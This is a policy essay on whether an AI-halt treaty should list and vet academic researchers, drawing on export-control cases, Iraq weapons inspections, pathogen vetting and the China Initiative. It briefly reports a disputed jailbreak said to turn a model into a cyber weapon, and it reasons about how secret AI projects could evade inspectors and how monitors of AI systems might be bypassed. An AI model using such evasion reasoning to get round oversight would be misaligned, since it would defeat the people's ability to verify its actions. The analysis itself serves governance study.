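Suppose a professor and two doctoral students, one of them a Chinese citizen on a student visa, develop a cheaper way to train language models. They test it on a small model of their own, and a company lets them use an unreleased model to generate some of the training text. They plan to publish everything they produce.

| Item | Status under the regulations | What would change it |
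|---|---|---|
| The paper | Exempt | A sponsor gains the right to block publication |
| The source code | Exempt | The group decides to keep some of it private |
| The weights of the group's own model | Exempt if the group intends to release them | The group keeps them to start a company |
| The company's unreleased model | Not exempt, because it is an input | The company publishes it |

The Chinese student could work on the first three items without a licence. The group could also send drafts to foreign co-authors and journal reviewers, because the neighbouring section of the *Code of Federal Regulations* (2018) allows this when the authors intend to publish.

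The company's model is a harder case. If the company handed over the weights, showing them to the student would probably be a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Whether this required a licence would depend on the controls in force at the time. If the student could only send prompts to the model and read its replies, it is unclear whether that would be an export. This question became a national issue in June 2026.

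Publication usually puts software beyond the regulations, but published encryption software can remain subject to them unless it meets extra conditions. Treaty negotiators could use a similar exception to keep a narrow class of published AI code under legal control, though this would not make the code any easier to retrieve.

### J. Reece Roth and the Air Force drones

J. Reece Roth was a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee. His group worked on an Air Force project to control small drones with electrically charged gas instead of moving flaps. The Air Force had hired a local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, which passed part of the work to the university. Roth gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from the project, and took some of the data on a trip to China.

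In September 2008, a federal jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011.

Roth had broken the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a stricter set of rules for military technology with its own research exclusion. In the wording that Oklahoma State University quotes, university research does not qualify for the exclusion if the researchers accept limits on publishing it, or if the government funds it and places specific controls on who can see the results. The Air Force work came with export restrictions, and Roth ignored a warning about them from the university's export control officer, so this was not a difficult case about where basic science ends.

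The appeals court also held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the official list of military technology. If a treaty's criminal penalties followed this standard, they would apply to a professor who disregarded a warning, but not to an open-source volunteer who had never heard of the rules.

Roth had also published widely during a long academic career, including textbooks, so he was neither clearly an "open" researcher nor clearly a "closed" one. The exclusion can handle such cases because it applies to one project at a time. A personnel list names people, so its drafters would have to decide whether one confidential contract was enough to put a professor on it.

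### Ron Fouchier and the H5N1 flu virus

The Roth case depended on restrictions attached to a contract. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had no such restrictions. In 2011 his team altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The Dutch government told him he needed an export licence before he could send the paper to *Science*, an American journal. Fouchier applied under protest, the government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper that June.

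His institution then went to court, arguing that he should never have needed a licence. EU export law has the same two exemptions as the Wassenaar rules, for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. In September 2013, a district court ruled that neither applied. The law defines basic research as work that does not primarily pursue a specific practical aim, and the court held that making the virus transmissible by air was such an aim. It also rejected the public-domain argument because Fouchier had combined known techniques in a new way. The court thought exemptions from a law against the spread of weapons should be narrow.

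In July 2015, an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, because the government had granted the licence and the institution therefore had no legal interest in challenging it. The court did not decide whether the research was basic, so the case left no binding answer to that question.

The American exclusion would probably have covered the same paper, because Fouchier was free to publish it. The American test depends mostly on whether researchers can publish, while the European one depends on what the research is for. This difference matters a lot for AI. A group looking for a cheaper training method clearly has a practical aim, and such methods often combine known techniques in a new way. On the Dutch district court's reasoning, the group could fail the European test on both grounds, while a theorist who studied why neural networks learn at all would probably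 pass.

European universities have struggled to apply the rule. Janssen, a speaker quoted in Export Compliance Daily (2021), said that large universities produce 10,000 to 15,000 publications a year. Even if export controls covered a small percentage of them, someone would have to examine a couple of hundred papers, and Janssen said it was unclear whether the researcher or the publisher was the exporter. An AI treaty that required licences for papers would create the same work, and would have to specify who applies when a paper has authors from several countries.

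### The 2025 rule on model weights

Weights are easier to classify than research papers, because officials can check whether anyone can download them. In January 2025, BIS issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which put weights on the US export control list. The rule covered only what BIS called "advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would refuse by default, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). The rule made an exception for companies based in certain allied countries.

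The AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights, whatever their size. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the rule's security guidelines for data centres, which also state that they do not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". "Intentional" excludes leaks and thefts. But a company could have avoided the control on a dangerous model by releasing its weights to everybody, and a halt could not allow that loophole.

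Universities were unlikely to reach the threshold. Apertus, the largest of the open projects in the previous section, used about a sixteenth of the computation that would have triggered it.

The rule did include some vetting of people. Foreign data centres that wanted a general authorisation to import chips had to check the background of anyone with unescorted access. They had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because these checks concerned access to machines, they would not have covered a machine-learning professor who never entered the building.

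In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the repeal had not yet happened, so the rule was still legally in effect, as the law firm Pillsbury reported. BIS formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

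The replacement is a control on computing power. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Most people who use a frontier model never receive its weights. They send it prompts over the internet, and until June 2026 the US government did not treat this as an export.

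Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the jailbreak could turn Fable into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

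Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item. That section concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country.

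Such private notices are called "is informed" letters. The Commerce Department had never issued one this broad, though it had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

The claim that using a model amounts to exporting it was the weakest part of the legal case. Harvard Law Review argues that a user who reads a model's answers never sees its weights or source code, so the company has probably not released any technology. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a practice called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though a programmer can work back from one to something like its source code.

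BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that particular answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. That theory would not obviously justify banning all use by foreigners.

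### Did the research exclusion matter?

The fundamental research exclusion (section 734.8) appears to have played no part in the dispute. The letter's legal grounds did not concern university research, and the analyses by Mayer Brown, Rozenshtein and *Harvard Law Review* do not discuss the exclusion. A foreign student who used Fable through a university account was in the same position as a foreign bank employee.

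The exclusion would not have helped such a student anyway. It could have exempted the student's own results, but not the models, which were an input to the research. *Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic might have relied on a separate exception for software already widely available, but it is doubtful that a model people can use but not download would qualify.

The government restored access in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff, and for organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the named organisations as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The annex listed institutions, so the government did not have to list their foreign employees individually.

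Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious use. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. An Anthropic customer had sued a week before the withdrawal, but the withdrawal removed the urgency of the case. It remains unclear whether access to a model counts as an export.

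The government has continued to treat open models differently. In August, the White House left them out of its voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

### Who decides the doubtful cases

The line is fairly clear when officials can apply it by reading a contract or checking whether weights are online. It becomes unreliable when they have to judge the purpose of research, as in Fouchier's case, or predict what people might do with a model, as with Fable. Under a treaty, officials would have to make such judgements about much AI research, because the drafts restrict methods according to how far they might advance capabilities.

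The three cases also had different decision-makers. Under US export rules, researchers and their university normally decide for themselves whether the exclusion applies, and risk prosecution if they get it wrong. The Dutch government insisted on deciding before publication. In June 2026, a cabinet secretary made the decision in a private letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that other departments had not conducted a review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). Four members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked what criteria the department used and whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same capabilities.

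Letting researchers decide for themselves whether they can publish requires few resources, but it is a better fit for an agreement under which a mistake does little harm than for a halt. A treaty that required approval in advance would need a deadline for the decision and a rule for missed deadlines. Treating silence as consent would let dangerous papers through when the authority was slow, while treating it as refusal could hold up harmless ones indefinitely.

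### What a treaty would have to specify

Negotiators would first have to decide whether they were exempting projects or people. US law exempts the results of projects, but a recent proposal in Congress came close to creating a list of academics. Mayer Brown describes a draft amendment to the 2026 defence budget law that would have applied to Pentagon-funded university research relating to export-controlled items. Universities would have had to identify the researchers, from principal investigators to team members, track what they did after leaving, and report any later work with listed foreign organisations. Congress left the amendment out of the final law.

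An AI treaty could use a similar trigger, listing academics only while they work on a confidential frontier project and for a fixed period afterwards. Roth would have been listed when he joined the Air Force project, whatever else he was publishing. A professor who did only open research would never be listed.

A treaty that added a review before publication, as Scher proposes for high-risk researchers, could also undermine the American exclusion. Under section 734.8, government-funded research that officials can block from publication does not qualify until the researchers have satisfied that control and are free to publish. If the technology was on a control list, a laboratory waiting for clearance might therefore need licences before its foreign students could see their own group's results. The regulations already treat research that scientists voluntarily submit for government review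 as intended for publication, once they release it in line with the review. Governments could extend that treatment to treaty reviews, but they would have to change their export rules.

The treaty would also need a rule for access to unreleased models. A professor might publish every result and still have early access to a company's most capable system, which could interest inspectors more than anything in the papers. The company would know who had access, so it could report their names. Universities would not have to register anyone, and academics without such access would stay off the list.

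## Would listing academics help inspectors find hidden work?

A list of academics would be worth its drawbacks only if it led inspectors to projects they would otherwise miss. The closest precedent is Security Council resolution 1441, which in November 2002 gave UN weapons inspectors the right to the names of everyone who worked, or had worked, in Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, including the associated research. Inspectors could also interview people without an Iraqi official present, in Iraq or abroad.

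The IAEA handled the nuclear side, and a UN commission called UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, handled the other fields. UNMOVIC's predecessor, UNSCOM, had inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998, so the inspectors had many names of their own to compare with Iraq's.

### The names Iraq supplied

Blix requested the list on 12 December 2002. A UN spokesman said it should run "from the top down to the level of scientists and engineers", according to Dawn's *Iraq drafting requested list of scientists*. Sixteen days later, the inspectors received more than 500 names, the IAEA (2002) announced.

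Iraq's list had 117 people for chemical weapons, 120 for biological weapons and 156 for missiles. In *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, Blix (2003) called this response inadequate because it left out people Iraq itself had named in earlier declarations. Later that month, in *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) compared the roughly 400 names in these fields with the more than 3,500 people whom UNSCOM had interviewed or knew from documents and other sources. Iraq had named about one in nine of them. It had since added some 80 names, raising the proportion to about one in seven.

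The chemical list was especially short. Iraq named fewer than 132 specialists for the whole programme, but UNMOVIC (2003) had records of more than 325 people who had done research or held responsible posts at a single site, Muthanna. On 14 March 2003, Iraq supplied another 183 chemical names, according to the IAEA (2003). Even with these, its total was below the inspectors' figure for Muthanna, and inspections ended a few days later.

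Iraq was more forthcoming about work it admitted to. It gave UNMOVIC 685 names for its current missile programmes. The IAEA eventually received the names and workplaces of 430 key technical staff from the past nuclear programme. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes them as the great majority of the essential people.

Iraq's lists were badly incomplete, but it would have been a mistake to treat the missing names as evidence of hidden weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme.

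Inspectors under an AI treaty would also find it harder to notice who was missing from a list. They could check it against published papers, but they would have nothing like UNSCOM's files on people who had worked in secret.

### Iraqi scientists at universities

The resolution covered people according to what they had worked on, so a professor who had once worked on weapons belonged on the list even if a colleague did not. Blix gave his totals by type of weapon, so they do not show how many of the people listed worked at universities.

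Inspectors in Iraq took an interest in academics. UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme* (2002) reported that their first interview after a four-year gap was with an expert at Baghdad Technical University. He was almost certainly Sabah Abdel-Nour, who taught there and, according to PBS (2002), said he had once been part of the nuclear programme.

That interview took place on 24 December, four days before Iraq delivered its list. The university had about 600 lecturers, and the IAEA team asked for one particular scientist. The inspectors already knew whom they wanted, so a register of all 600 would have added very little.

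Three days later, the IAEA interviewed a metallurgist, Kathem Mujbel, about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Some governments suspected that the tubes were for enriching uranium. The IAEA knew that Mujbel had played no part in the old nuclear programme, so he did not belong on a list of the programme's staff, but it wanted his technical knowledge. He complained on state television that the inspectors had pressed him for other people's names, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Inspectors interview Iraqi scientist*. The inspectors' spokesman then had to explain that an earlier statement about the interview had not accused Iraq of running a secret nuclear programme.

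### What the interviews yielded

Most of the people UNMOVIC approached were unwilling to talk in private. By late January it had asked 11 people, and all of them insisted on either having an Iraqi official present or speaking at the government's monitoring office. Blix thought they might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. A biological weapons scientist gave the first interview without a government monitor on 6 February (Dawn's *Scientist accepts private interview*, 2003). The inspectors had held 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested by the time they left, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

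The IAEA interviewed 17 people, choosing both the people and the places. At first the interviewees refused to speak without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone but asked for the conversation to be taped, and eventually two spoke with neither an observer nor a tape. Even so, the IAEA found most of the interviews significantly helpful.

The clearest benefit of the nuclear list was reassurance. The IAEA used it alongside interviews to work out what had happened to the group that developed Iraq's uranium centrifuges between 1987 and 1991. Fewer than a third of the group's staff still worked at the successor company, and the core of expertise seemed to have largely broken up. Blix had hoped for such evidence, since specialists who have moved to peaceful jobs lend some support to a government's claim that a programme has ended.

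An AI treaty could use a list of former frontier-model engineers in the same way. If most of them had moved to hospitals, banks and medical research, a secret successor project would look less likely. Adding professors who had never built a frontier model would add little to that evidence.

Information about where people work can also mislead inspectors. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to search for weapons after the invasion, heard that Saddam Hussein had ordered the head of Iraq's atomic energy commission to keep nuclear scientists together so that their skills would be available for new projects. A personnel list that included current workplaces might have shown this cluster, and an inspector could easily have mistaken it for a bomb programme. University departments normally bring specialists together, so a cluster of academics would be even harder to interpret.

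UNMOVIC settled less through its interviews. In June 2003 Blix reported no evidence that Iraq had resumed its weapons programmes, but said that neither inspections nor Iraqi explanations had shortened the long list of items unaccounted for (UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). The main weapon that inspectors ordered Iraq to destroy was the Al Samoud 2 missile, whose range exceeded the legal limit of 150 kilometres. They learned of the excess range from Iraq's own declarations (UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman*, 2003), and a panel of missile experts confirmed it.

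Interviews were more useful alongside other evidence. In a later review of the inspectors' investigation of the nerve agent VX, UNMOVIC (2005) concluded that only a combination of tools could uncover undeclared activity. Purchase records had revealed large imports of the ingredients, and searches had found some documents. With evidence like that, an interviewer can ask a scientist about a specific shipment.

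Inspectors under an AI treaty would probably have weaker powers than those in Iraq had. The Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after it lost a war, and UNMOVIC thought the right to go anywhere at any time was unlikely to be a model for other agreements. The United States and China would hardly accept it. But researchers in open societies would have much less to fear from speaking honestly than Iraqi scientists did.

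### How many people a list would cover

The number of AI researchers depends on how much skill a person needs to count as one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the top AI conferences have about 70,000 attendees. They also cite an industry leader who would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model. The widest estimate they give runs to tens of millions and includes all software engineers and everyone at AI chip companies. They consider tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

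A list of 150 people would probably contain few academics, because hardly anyone outside a large company has run a frontier training project. Expanding the list from company staff to conference-goers would add many academics. Comparing the sizes of the two lists is therefore a convenient way to estimate what listing academics would add, although many people at conferences work in industry and some attend several conferences a year.

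### Interviewing 5,000 people or 70,000

Suppose that inspectors interview everyone on a list, catch half of those doing banned research and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. Suppose also that 20 people are doing banned research, 18 of them in the top companies. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

If inspectors interview only the 5,000 company staff, they find 9 of the 18 violators there and wrongly flag 1% of the other 4,982 people, or about 50. If they interview all 70,000, they find 10 of the 20 violators and flag about 700 innocent people. The extra 65,000 interviews find one more violator and produce about 650 more false alarms.

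The result changes if the violators are mostly academics. Suppose only 4 of the 20 work for the top companies and the other 16 are among the remaining 65,000 people. For simplicity, assume those 65,000 are all academics or open-source contributors.

| Whom inspectors interview | Violators among them | Violators found | False alarms | Share of flagged people who are violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
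| Company staff, if most violators work there | 18 of 5,000 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Company staff, if most violators are academics | 4 of 5,000 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Everyone, in either case | 20 of 70,000 | 10 | 700 | 1.4% |

Listing academics now raises the number of violators found from 2 to 10, with about 81 extra false alarms for each extra violator instead of 650. Someone who believes most banned research would happen at universities therefore has a much better argument for listing academics.

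But even then, inspectors are more likely to find a violator by interviewing a company employee than an academic. In this example, 1 in 1,250 company staff is breaking the rules. The rate among academics is lower, about 1 in 4,000, because there are so many more of them. Academics would have to account for about 93% of all violators before interviewing a randomly chosen academic was as useful.

A false alarm might lead to a few further questions, or to a search of someone's computers and a rumour that ends their career. Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by interviewing the 710 flagged people again. If the second interview was as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, they would be left with 5 violators and 7 innocent people, but would have let go half of the violators they had found. In reality the mistakes would often be related, since someone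 who gets nervous in one interview may well be nervous in the next.

The workload also differs a lot. A hundred interviewers, each seeing two people a day, could finish 5,000 interviews in five weeks but would need about 17 months for 70,000. By then, many of the students on the original list would have graduated.

Even 50% accuracy may be too optimistic. Scher suggests adding lie detectors to interviews with high-risk researchers. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, which is reasonable for a few suspects. If 70,000 people were tested, however, a weak signal would mostly prompt investigations of innocent people.

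### One project or many

If all 20 people work on the same project, one confession could expose it. Assuming inspectors have an independent 50% chance of catching each person, the probability that all 20 escape is about one in a million. If only 4 of the 20 work for companies and inspectors interview nobody else, the probability that all 4 escape is 1 in 16, so inspectors would still have a 94% chance of finding the project without interviewing any academics.

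These odds are too optimistic, since members of a secret project would rehearse their answers together, and a government could threaten all of them. But the example does show that a list of academics matters most when a project consists entirely of academics. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding a project through members who come from the top companies, but without such members, interviews with company staff will reveal the project only if one of those staff has heard about it.

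A purely academic project would have trouble testing its ideas on large models. The strongest case for listing academics is therefore that a small university group might find a wholly new approach to AI, tell nobody in industry, and use too few chips to be noticed. This could happen, but listing the group would help inspectors only if they knew which unusual ideas to ask about.

The sums also hold only if violators are on the list. A professor working secretly at a public university would probably be on it, because the university would have no reason to leave them out. But a government running its own secret project would have a strong reason to omit the people working on it. If it named only one in nine of them, as Iraq at first did, about 2 of the 20 violators would be on the list and interviews would find one of them. The number of false alarms would hardly change, since the government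 could still list all its innocent researchers.

Inspectors would do much better if they used other evidence to choose whom to interview. Suppose they find an unexplained cluster of chips at a university, and 5 of the 50 people with access to it are doing banned research. On the same assumptions about accuracy, interviewing all 50 would find two or three violators and probably flag nobody else. The inspectors would need those 50 names, but the university could supply them that week. A standing list would mainly save time and make it harder for the university to leave someone out.

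Scher roughly ranks eight ways to find secret projects by priority and puts interviews fourth, behind whistleblowers and two kinds of intelligence gathering. Whistleblowers come forward because they know something, so a whistleblower programme does not require questioning thousands of people who know nothing about secret projects.

### When AI systems do the research

A personnel list becomes less useful if a secret project needs fewer people. Frazier and Chandar describe AI agents at OpenAI doing 3.1 days of work for each day a researcher works. If a hidden group had that much help, 5 people could do the work of about 20.

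A smaller team is easier to hide. If each person has a 50% chance of being caught, the probability that everyone escapes is about one in a million for a team of 20, 3% for a team of 5, 25% for a team of 2, and 50% for one person working alone. A smaller team also has fewer potential whistleblowers.

A hidden group might not get the same help, however. OpenAI's agents run on the company's own models and a great many chips, and routine coding may be no substitute for an expert's judgement. Scher says humans remain important in AI research, though this may change substantially within several years. It is also unclear how much a shortage of computing power limits that research. If the main obstacle is running experiments on large clusters, extra AI researchers will not help a hidden project much, and tracking chips will remain effective. If it is ideas and programming, a hidden project could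 make rapid progress with capable agents on a small cluster.

Once AI systems can do the research and "only compute is needed", as Scher puts it, a secret project could have almost no staff for inspectors to interview. Its owner could run as many copies of these systems as the chips allowed, and none of them would appear in employment records. Scher points out that AI systems are considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially smaller models that can run on consumer hardware.

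Before that point, automation could strengthen the case for including academics. A professor with a few students and capable agents might do work that used to require a company's engineering team. But the same agents would help people who know much less about AI. Once a competent programmer could direct the agents, inspectors would learn little from somebody's publications or job title. A list of everyone able to do the work would grow towards Scher's estimate of tens of millions. Interviewing even 10 million people with a 1% error rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms.

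Scher therefore suggests monitoring the AI systems themselves. Inspectors could use automated classifiers to check what people ask models to do on monitored chips, or allow those chips to run only approved models. Monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring a person. But users might disguise banned research as something harmless, and running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly every relevant cluster.

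A treaty could also try to stop AI systems from becoming good enough to replace researchers. One of Scher's examples would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and cap its score on tests of AI research. If such limits worked, research would still need human experts, and a list of them would stay useful for longer. Scher concedes that nobody can yet reliably determine the upper limit of a model's abilities, and governments would have to act before capable models spread. If someone stole or published the weights of a model that could do the research, inspectors would need to know who had those weights and enough chips to run them, whether or not those people had ever worked in AI.

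## What listing and vetting have cost academic research

A list that rarely exposed a hidden project might still be worth having if it placed almost no burden on universities. No AI treaty has tested this, so the evidence has to come from measures that governments have applied to other scientists. The two most informative examples are the United States' background checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens and its campaign of criminal investigations that fell mainly on academics of Chinese origin.

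### Clearance to handle dangerous pathogens

In 1995 an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group used a faked letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier. No law barred him from having them. Congress responded with a registration system for laboratories that shipped or received the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Morse co-chaired the government committee that designed the system's framework. After letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001, two further laws extended registration to every laboratory that possessed a select agent and added checks on individuals.

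According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a university tells the programme who needs access, and the person fills in a form and gives fingerprints. The FBI then checks its records for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction or being in the country unlawfully. Clearance lasts up to three years. Someone who loses it can appeal but remains barred during the appeal.

Clearance depends on access to the pathogen, not on expertise. In a university anthrax laboratory, the professor, the doctoral students and any cleaner who could open the freezer all need clearance. Someone who only has to enter the room can go in with a cleared escort. A colleague who models epidemics on a computer needs no clearance, however much they know about anthrax. A similar AI register would cover people who could log in to a very large cluster or copy unreleased weights, and would leave out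 most professors.

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had clearance, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. They worked at 230 registered organisations, 36% of them academic. That year the programme granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people. The check therefore excludes very few applicants, and most of the harm to research must come from delay, paperwork and people who never apply.

The field has shrunk since the end of 2012, when more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities had clearance. These totals do not show whether laboratories left because of the rules or for other reasons.

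### Fewer papers per dollar

In 2010, Dias and colleagues, led by Elizabeth Casman at Carnegie Mellon University, compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws changed. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover. They divided the number of research papers on each organism by the US funding for it. The results in the table come from Morse, and the last column is calculated from them.

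| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research on *Klebsiella*, an unregulated bacterium, also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase. If costs for anthrax and Ebola would otherwise have risen as they did for *Klebsiella*, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

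Even that may overstate the effect of the rules. Funding for research on these pathogens rose sharply after 2001, and a field may spend much of a sudden increase on equipment and training before the papers appear. Morse adds that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, or for the rising cost of animals and experiments in high-security laboratories. The total number of papers rose, newcomers entered the field and more institutions took part, although authors also left at a higher rate than in *Klebsiella* research.

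The effect on foreign collaboration was mixed. Joint papers between American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola but declined for anthrax. The anthrax decline occurred only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, where the access rules should have mattered least.

### Vetting people or guarding buildings

Dias and colleagues measured the combined effect of everything that changed after 2001, so their figures cannot separate the effect of checking people from that of securing laboratories. The cost of a paper rose far more for anthrax than for Ebola, although the personal checks were the same for both. Ebola work already required laboratories with the highest level of containment, so anthrax laboratories may have had more new security to pay for. Differences in funding could also explain the gap.

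Researchers have complained mostly about physical security and paperwork. Casman told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that laboratories were diverting research money to cameras, guards and walls, and that scientists had to record exact sample volumes even when moving droppers of bacteria between containers. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research funds on security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the personal check the most effective part of the system. However, these investigators had stayed in the field, and Morse also mentions prominent scientists who announced they would give up select agent research rather than comply.

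Vetting can become slow when an employer adds its own requirements. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, told Grant that getting into a high-containment laboratory took her about a month in 1998 but took new staff six to nine months by 2010. That wait included psychological and medical testing, and the Army's rules were stricter than the law required. A nine-month wait would take up more than a third of a two-year postdoctoral contract.

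An AI register would not need guards or freezer locks, so the fivefold figure for anthrax is a poor estimate of the burden it would impose. If 70,000 researchers each spent an hour a year confirming their details, the total would be about 40 working years, which is small for a field of that size. The larger risk is that researchers would fear what a government might do with the information.

### The China Initiative

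The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that the initiative mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions on federal grant applications. The government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged two dozen. It dropped the name in early 2022.

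Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT, was one of those it charged. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 42% were afraid of conducting research. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% had considered not applying for more. The headline figure that 72% "do not feel safe" combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure.

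Far more people were afraid than the government investigated. Engineers and computer scientists were among the most fearful, which is relevant to AI. Among respondents who meant to avoid federal grants, 84% said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. A treaty register would also require forms, and academics with posts in two countries would find them the hardest to fill in correctly.

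The survey probably overstates the fear. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's case, distributed it through its members and Chinese-American professional associations. People the Initiative had affected were more likely to answer, and respondents knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues say that both problems exaggerate the results. They don't know what share of recipients replied.

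A University of Michigan survey at five universities had a known response rate of 32%. In that survey, 59% of respondents felt unsafe, but only 32% had thought about moving to Asia, compared with nearly half in the larger survey. The questions were worded differently in the two surveys, so sampling alone may not explain the gap.

Fear of the government was only one reason respondents felt unsafe. Among those who felt unsafe, 67% blamed investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65% blamed anti-Asian hate and violence. The survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and nobody had asked the same people the same questions before 2018.

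### Did more scientists leave?

Scientists who think about leaving may not leave, so Xie and colleagues also looked for departures in a database of scientific papers. They counted scientists with Chinese surnames who had published first from a US institution and later switched to one in China. The table gives their totals for selected years, with an extrapolation in the last row.

| Year | All fields | Engineering and computer science |
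|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 370 | 77 |
| 2018 | 1,062 | 196 |
| 2021 | 1,490 | 298 |
| 2021, at the 2010–2018 growth rate | About 1,580 | About 280 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that departures accelerated after 2018. The annual total across all fields did grow by more people each year, about 143 compared with 87 before, but its growth rate fell from 14% a year to 12%. In engineering and computer science, the growth rate rose slightly, from 12% to 15%, which amounts to only about 20 more departures in 2021 than the earlier rate would have produced.

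These counts have other weaknesses. A departure is dated by the first paper without a US address, which may come a year or more after the decision to move. Chinese universities were offering returning scientists more money and status throughout this period, but pandemic travel restrictions may have kept some people in the United States who would otherwise have left. The departure data are therefore consistent with a small effect but are not good evidence of an exodus.

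Losing a few people can still matter. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and became dean of an AI institute at Peking University. Inspectors could track a move like that under a treaty both countries had joined, but a register might also push people into countries outside the treaty.

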